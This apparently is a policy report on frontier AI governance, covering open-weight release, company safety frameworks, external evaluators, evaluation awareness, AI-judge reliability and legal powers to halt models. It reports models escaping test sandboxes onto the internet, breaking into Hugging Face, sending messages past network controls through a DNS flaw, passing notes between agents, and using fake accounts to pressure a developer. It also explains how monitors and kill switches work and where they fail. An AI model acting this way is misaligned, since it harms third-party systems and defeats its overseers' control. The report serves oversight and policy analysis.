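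Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading US models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, considers Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. A ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI's work on the Firefox browser supports the point about speed, because GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases,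 at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker there needs only the model, while the defender also has to get the update to every user.

This evidence supports testing before release more strongly than a general ban. A short delay does users little harm, since they can keep using existing models, and a developer can't recall the weights if a test after release finds a danger. Two weeks is probably enough to find an obvious danger, but not for hospitals and software companies to prepare for it. When tests reveal a serious hacking ability, a developer could give defenders access for several months before publishing. This depends on the developer's cooperation, and the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover open models at first.

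### Whether the leaders' advantage is temporary

Open releases are not the only way for powerful AI to spread. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders anyway. Their argument uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute (C) rises, but by less and less:

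loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts there and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and algorithms make each dollar go about 3.9 times as far every year, for both of them. The large developer's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year, and its lead after t years is

lead = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

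The lead is 0.12 after one year and peaks at 0.20 after a little over three. After ten years it falls to 0.09, although the large developer is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the lead peaks after about ten years.

Evidence from real models offers some support for this. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the training compute of GPT-5, which was released five months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's general capability index. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and the difference in scores is within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 also used less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

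Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that models with a small difference in loss can differ greatly in ability. Their model describes learning to predict human text, and they are unsure whether it applies when AI learns by trial and error or from data it generated. A slight advantage may also decide a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender. The leaders could therefore stay ahead in hacking even if everyone's models write equally well.

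If the argument is right, regulators have a "governance window", Gundlach and colleagues' term for a period when the most capable models belong to a few organisations that can be regulated directly. Those organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them, but they can also use the time to accumulate power. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that faster investment might even help safety, because a careful developer with a larger lead would have more time for safety research.

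Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1,000 times the effective compute that both developers start with. Under their assumptions, the large developer reaches it after 2.6 years and the small one after 5.1, a head start of about two and a half years. If the large developer's spending grows twice as fast, the head start lengthens to three years, but only because the large developer reaches the ability six or seven months sooner. The small developer still gets there after 5.1 years, so society as a whole has no more time to prepare. The head start would also end as soon as somebody stole or published the weights, which makes faster investment unwise until security is much better.

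## What AI companies promise to have ready at each threshold

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research group GovAI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance from the same autumn, recommended that companies across the industry set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

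### The six parts of a commitment

A complete commitment names a dangerous capability, a test for it, the required safeguards, when they must be in place, who decides, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. A company can get around a commitment that lacks any of these. Without a test, for instance, the company never has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold.

Tests also have to bring out a model's full abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists the intention to do this as a common part of these frameworks. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its early tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low.

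The table compares three companies' frameworks on hacking.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No threshold for hacking | "High" and, above it, "Critical" | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Test | None tied to a threshold | The company's own tests | Early-warning tests with an alert level below the threshold |
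| Safeguards due | None specified for hacking | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A written case that the risk is acceptable, and security for the weights |
| Due by | – | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
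| If not ready | The company may pause, but has not promised to | No release at High; at Critical, development should stop too | No general release |

The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising because its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In practice, Anthropic blocks hacking requests on some models, such as Fable 5, but it could remove those blocks without changing its framework.

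Nobody outside the companies has the final say. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Anthropic, the board and a separate trust must also approve the decision to go ahead if the company justifies it largely by the risks that rivals' models already pose.

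### What is due before training, internal use and release

Most safeguards are due only before release. OpenAI's Critical threshold is an exception because it requires safeguards during development. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the goal as a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the safety case an aspiration and has published only initial guidelines.

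Before staff can use a model outside the isolated research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. OpenAI sees this step as a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so it installs the same filters against hacking and biological misuse that it uses for the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises these rules, which OpenAI published in November. OpenAI leaves further safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and a public report on the results until the stage before release. Outside testers also take part at that stage for the most capable models.

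Anthropic's rules for internal use rely more on disclosure. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model in the meantime.

### Promises that changed near a threshold

Companies have revised several commitments shortly before the commitments would have mattered most.

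| Date | Change | What was close | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests models every six months instead of every three | It had just missed a test deadline by three days | Rushed tests are worse tests |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Its stricter ASL-3 standard, introduced two months later | Capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
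| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards | Stronger models across the industry | A rival's release could change the overall risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | ASL-3, introduced the same month | Misuse is likelier through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to hold back whatever its rivals do | Automated AI research | If careful companies pause alone, careless ones set the pace |
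| July 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for automated research excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | Automated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a broader framework covering training | Its Critical threshold for hacking | Models can be dangerous before release |

The February change is the most important. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

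A promise that a company can rewrite just before it applies is of little use to anyone who has to plan around it. Rewriting one doesn't prove bad faith, though, because a company learns most about a threshold as it gets close, and some early rules were badly designed. OpenAI's August revision also made its rules stricter. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

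Anthropic still promises to delay a model that has crossed its automated-research threshold if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards. OpenAI's clause about rivals has a similar weakness, so a single company that ignores safety could release both Anthropic and OpenAI from their strictest commitments.

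### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to keep them off the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

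Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found that it could write files to an internal service for fetching software packages. Agents meant to be separate left each other messages there and reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped working on July 4, and OpenAI began its security response the next day, 日本時事新聞 reports.

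OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Other developers had similar failures. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, as CNN reported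 in August and The Indian Express in September.

Safeguards that start at release could not have prevented these break-ins. The OpenAI case also shows that a model can do real damage well below the level at which the strictest safeguards are due. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about as large as the research model, later failed every attempt at AISI's hardest test, and OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until Astra.

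### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

A second warning came on August 7, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. As recently as December 2025, the company had only begun to plan as though new models could reach High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). On August 18, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

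Anthropic had said days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic had usually been more openly cautious than OpenAI. Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards looks less justified since October, when it reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

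OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who should stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the inference it covers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

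On September 20, another research model got around its network restrictions during training. While working on a search task, it found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff missed the 30-minute target. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

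In October OpenAI ended internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November it introduced a central system that can stop any research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. The system also stops the models if it fails. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model, so it doesn't rely on researchers to build an off switch into their own programs. Because the 35 seconds start only once somebody decides to stop the job, the system would not have helped much in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding.

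### Which controls came before the threshold

August 7, when OpenAI first thought Astra might be Critical, is a reasonable date for checking what was ready.

| Control | Status on August 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of Critical and a rule requiring safeguards during development | In place |
| Monitoring of internal coding agents and frontier training | Partial |
| Stronger isolation of research work | Begun after the July break-in, unfinished |
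| Monitoring of all Astra use involving tools | Required from that day |
| Safety documents before reinforcement learning continues | Guidelines followed on September 28 |
| No live internet access in frontier training | Announced in October |
| Central halt within 35 seconds | Announced in November |

OpenAI had made the right promise in advance but had not built most of what it needed to keep it. Once it recognised the danger, it slowed down, keeping a significant amount of Astra work paused until it could move to more secure environments, as its framework called for. It took only about four months after the July break-in to introduce the central halt, far less time than most laws take.

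The company could catch up because the damage was limited and it still controlled the models. If a model had copied its own weights to an outside server during those four months, the company might have been unable to recover it. The controls on training and testing also take fairly little work compared with the delays that followed, so other developers have little reason to wait until their own models reach a threshold to adopt these controls.

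### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose a different kind of threshold, a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Frontier developers would agree on the limit and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing it. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

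*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up control over the future. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

Developers would need a common measure to know when they had reached a limit. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

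perplexity = e^loss

Loss here is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so if the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. To make their numbers comparable, companies would have to test on the same text and allow for differences in how their models split words.

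Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. He published OpenAI's perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for defining such a limit and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because a more efficient training run reaches the limit sooner.

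Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A company could therefore stop the first stage just short of the limit and make the model much stronger afterwards.

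Ivanov partly measured the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by comparing open models that had the same perplexity after their first stage of training. Their scores on Epoch AI's general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. If the same held for frontier developers, a fixed limit on the first stage would at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take nearly two years (16 months to almost three years across the range of his estimate). Ivanov doubts that the result transfers well to closed models, particularly if a limit made companies put all their effort into later training.

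Perplexity also doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Somebody would have to decide which perplexity value is too far, and tests of actual skills would probably inform that decision better. So a perplexity limit makes more sense as an early warning alongside direct tests of hacking, biology and AI research than as the only limit. Measuring perplexity should start now, because each company already has the data and a long record would make later limits easier to set.

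### Whether promises lead to laws or delay them

Supporters of voluntary frameworks say that companies can try out rules before governments make them compulsory. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was written by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023 and wanted frameworks to create urgency inside companies. If a company has said it can't safely train a given model without certain safeguards, its staff have a reason to build them in time.

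Planning safeguards in advance has worked at least once. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, including filters that check requests and answers in real time, and was using them when it applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 seven months later. Companies have also begun to adapt their procedures to legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act.

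Critics fear that voluntary promises make laws seem unnecessary, or that legislators will copy whatever the companies have already agreed to do. A law that only requires a company to follow its own framework lets the company decide how much to promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want outside rules. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI has asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. But general support commits a company to little, and technology companies lobbied to weaken California's law.

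The evidence that company frameworks help legislators write rules is stronger than the evidence that they delay those rules. The frameworks provide definitions, tests and reporting procedures that a government would otherwise have had to invent. But the revisions since 2024 give legislators no reason to wait for firmer commitments, because companies weakened several promises as their models approached the thresholds.

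A law could address this by barring a company from weakening a published safeguard without a regulator's agreement once the company's own tests show a model is near the relevant threshold. Companies might respond by promising less in the first place, so the law would also have to set minimum safeguards.

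## Testing systems that know more than their testers

Companies mostly use their own tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside evaluators can check those decisions if they have enough access, understand what they see and can publish their findings. They also need to know whether a model's answers are right, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people grading them.

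### What an outside evaluator needs

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, and testing the model alone won't reveal, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where its models run.

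In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Evaluators embedded in a company can also find things that nobody thought to show them.

A willing company can grant access quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed evaluators, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive access. OpenAI's chief executive made a similar promise on September 12, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start work at OpenAI in early December, nearly three months after that promise.

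Hiring evaluators takes longer. Anthropic wants people who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong and own no shares in the company they evaluate, but many people with that expertise presumably work for frontier developers. Funding is less of a problem than it was. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But that period runs until 2031, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

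Evaluators also need a record of how earlier models did on the same tests to tell whether a result is unusual. AISI started in November 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems over about two years. A new agency could copy AISI's tests in a few weeks, but it would still have to run them on several generations of models, and companies may have retired some of those models.

The tests themselves also have to be safe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during an AISI test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its testing about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating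 dangerous capabilities* (2026).

| Need | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Access and the right to publish | One to three months | Negotiating with the company |
| A secure place to test | About two months to improve an existing one | Engineering |
| Expert staff | Probably a year or more | Finding people with the skills and no conflict of interest |
| A baseline | About two years | Waiting for new models to test |

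### Who tests frontier models now

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes as voluntary, whereas the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers. METR has staff inside Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models.

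| Evaluator | Access | Staffing | Right to publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models before and after release, by agreement | The largest government team in its field, by its own account | Publishes many of its results | The company or the British government |
| CAISI | By agreement with each company | Commerce Department staff | Depends on the agreement | The company or the US government |
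| EU AI Office | By law | Commission officials and experts they appoint | Yes, but must protect trade secrets | EU legislators |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Six people | Yes, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Negotiated with each | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks | Yes, with wider redactions and some bans | OpenAI, which can also let the pilots lapse |

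A company that dislikes AISI's or CAISI's findings could refuse to share its next model before release. Neither body needs permission to test open-weight models.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

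Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people, is too close socially to AI company staff and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed the social ties. Gyges wrote a month before the terms came out, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. But although Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

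OpenAI gives its assessors less freedom. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant their requests for extra access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Findings about a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would therefore reach the committee but not the public.

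Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project, covering training, tests and internal use. Apollo's team can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of its promise of employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", which supports this criticism.

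Outsiders can notice what a company has missed, as METR (2026) did when it found gaps in a company's internal monitoring. But companies still decide how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on those decisions.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even an evaluator with full access has to be able to recognize a correct answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

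The model's score looked lower at first because the graders had marked several more answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The specialists corrected these, and the corrections showed that the model had been right in each case. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

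Some arithmetic shows why this happens more often as models improve. Let k be the share of errors in the answer key and m the share of problems the model gets wrong. If the model and the key never make the same mistake, the share of "wrong" marks that the model doesn't deserve is

k(1 − m) / (1 − (1 − k)(1 − m))

Suppose 6% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. If a model actually gets 30% of the problems wrong, only 12% of its answers marked wrong are correct. If it gets 2% wrong, that share rises to 75%, so an answer marked wrong is mostly a reason to check the key.

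The physicists could do that because each problem had a definite answer and took about a day to solve. Checking a research plan or a year-long project would be much harder. Experts who have often seen the model proved right may also start to accept its mistakes. And nobody rechecks a problem when the model's answer matches the answer key, so an error in both goes unnoticed.

### Tests that models recognise

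A model may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

That doesn't mean the model behaved differently in all of them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same whether or not it is a test. Testers have no problem with a model that recognises every test but always behaves the same. Anthropic estimated from readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points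 out that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Developers could estimate this by running the same scenario with and without the clues that give the test away.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

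Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in studies of the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. Records of ordinary work can help settle such questions, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there. This is a good reason to give evaluators access to logs of internal use.

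### Which methods still work

| Method | What people still have to judge | Does it work once AI surpasses the experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement means what they intended | Largely |
| Measured outcome | Whether the model was trying | Largely, if the model succeeds |
| Physical record | Whether the record is complete | Largely |
| Expert grading | The quality of the answer | Less well, especially without a definite answer |
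| AI grading | Whether the AI judge is reliable | Only as far as people can trust the judge |

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules, whether a person or a far more capable machine wrote the proof. AI agents recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and Chandra and colleagues cite a formal proof published with the solution. But most of what governments want to know about a model, such as whether it is honest, is very hard to state as a theorem.

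Testers can assess more by measuring outcomes, because they don't need to understand how the model achieved them. AISI, for example, could see that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a network without following every step of the attack. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a model that suspects it is being tested might hold back. Some outcomes, such as whether a new pathogen spreads, are too dangerous to measure.

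Physical records, such as electricity use, chip activity and logs on machines that the model can't alter, show what happened even if nobody understands why. The text in which a model reasons before it answers is also useful, but it may not remain so. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight, including this text, will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them. By December, AISI's tests indicated that several properties that make models easy to monitor were already weakening.

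Expert grading remains necessary for open-ended work. Chandra and colleagues think current agents have poor taste in choosing research problems, but they admit they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences. If models develop better taste than physicists, grading by physicists might not reveal it.

### Using AI to check AI

AI judges are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes that are hard to notice. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI's staff could discover this because they still did the work better than the models and could recognise the difference. If the models had done better than the staff, an unfair preference for their own output would have looked like good judgement.

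Chandra and colleagues avoided an AI judge because it would have added another source of error. They rewrote questions with formulas as answers so that the answers were numbers, which a simple program could compare. Companies already use AI judgement where answers can't be checked this way. Anthropic relied on its own models' ratings to estimate how much of its research Claude led, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments.

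Large searches may have to rely on AI reviewers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. An AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting records for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. At five minutes per transcript, one person would have needed more than 400 years to read the flagged ones.

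The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that finds only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The four may also have been easier to find than others, since the first search had found three.

Inspectors could learn more by hiding known incidents among the transcripts an AI judge reviews. If they plant 59 and the judge catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar incidents. Randomly checking transcripts the judge has cleared is a much weaker test for rare incidents. If people read 3,000 of those transcripts and find nothing, the rate of missed incidents could still be as high as 0.1%, or 9,200 in 9.2 million transcripts.

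Planted cases test only for the kinds of misbehaviour that people have already thought of. The judge might also recognise that a case is planted, or be too lenient towards a model similar to itself. Using a judge from a different developer, or an older model with a long record, would reduce this leniency, though an older model might miss what a newer one can hide.

### What to record and staff while people can still check

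AI may later make much of this work easier. A better model could search old logs again, write new tests or find mistakes in old grading, but it can't recover records that nobody kept. Developers should therefore already be keeping full logs of tests and internal use, including the models' reasoning, on machines that the models can't alter. They should also keep old versions of their models so evaluators can retest them with better tools. Both practices cost money and create risks, because logs can contain private data and thieves could steal an old model as easily as a new one.

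Evaluators also need a collection of cases that people have judged carefully, with their reasons and disagreements recorded. They could use it to test every later AI judge, as long as they keep it out of training data. They need to build it while people can still grade the work reliably. That period may end soon for physics calculations, but people can still do so for research plans and office work.

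A government that started from nothing in January 2027 would not have a two-year baseline until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. It would do better to use AISI's tests and results and spend the time hiring.

Governments may also have to pay to maintain human expertise. Until recently, some of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* would have made good first research projects for students. Chandra and colleagues think supervisors should no longer assign such problems to get the answer, since an agent can supply it for a few dollars. Students still learn how to do the calculations by working through them, and evaluators will need people who can find the mistake when a model's answer differs from the answer key.

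## Legal powers to inspect, license and halt

An outside evaluator can show that a model is dangerous, but usually only a government can make the company act. Governments can demand information, inspect a model, require approval before release, order a company to stop, or make it pay for harm. They could adopt some of these powers within days of an emergency, but others are of little use without years of preparation.

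### What each power needs

| Power | Who holds it over frontier models in December 2026 | How fast a government could create it in an emergency | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The European Commission and California; New York from January 2027 | Weeks to three months | A definition of who must report, and what |
| Inspect | The European Commission | Weeks for the law, a year or more for the staff | Experts, a secure place to test, earlier results for comparison |
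| Require approval | China, for products offered to its public; formally, no US or EU authority | Days by improvised means, a year or more for a fair system | Tests, a pass mark, a deadline for decisions, a right of appeal |
| Halt | The European Commission, within the EU market; the US government, through export controls | Days | Evidence of danger and a working off switch |
| Impose liability | Courts, and state attorneys general for fines | Months for a law, years for a judgment | A rule on who answers for a model's actions, and good records |

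Reporting is quick to set up because the companies do most of the work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from frontier developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The White House announced in late January 2024 that the department was doing so. A president could use the same law again, but the next president could cancel the order, as happened to Biden's.

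Legislators can also authorise inspections quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the US government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But an AI inspectorate would still have to find experts and build a record of earlier results, and a law can't speed that up much.

Approval before release takes the most preparation. The regulator has to know which tests to run and what results are good enough, and it has to decide quickly because each week of delay costs the company money. The Institute for Security and Technology found that many of the methods for this don't exist yet, and without them a licence gives little assurance that a model is safe.

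An order to halt an AI system may be hard to carry out. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop a single misbehaving job. That July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). OpenAI has since built such a switch for its research models.

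AI developers can already be held liable, but the extent of their liability is unclear. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI violated a state computer fraud law and cannot defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply.

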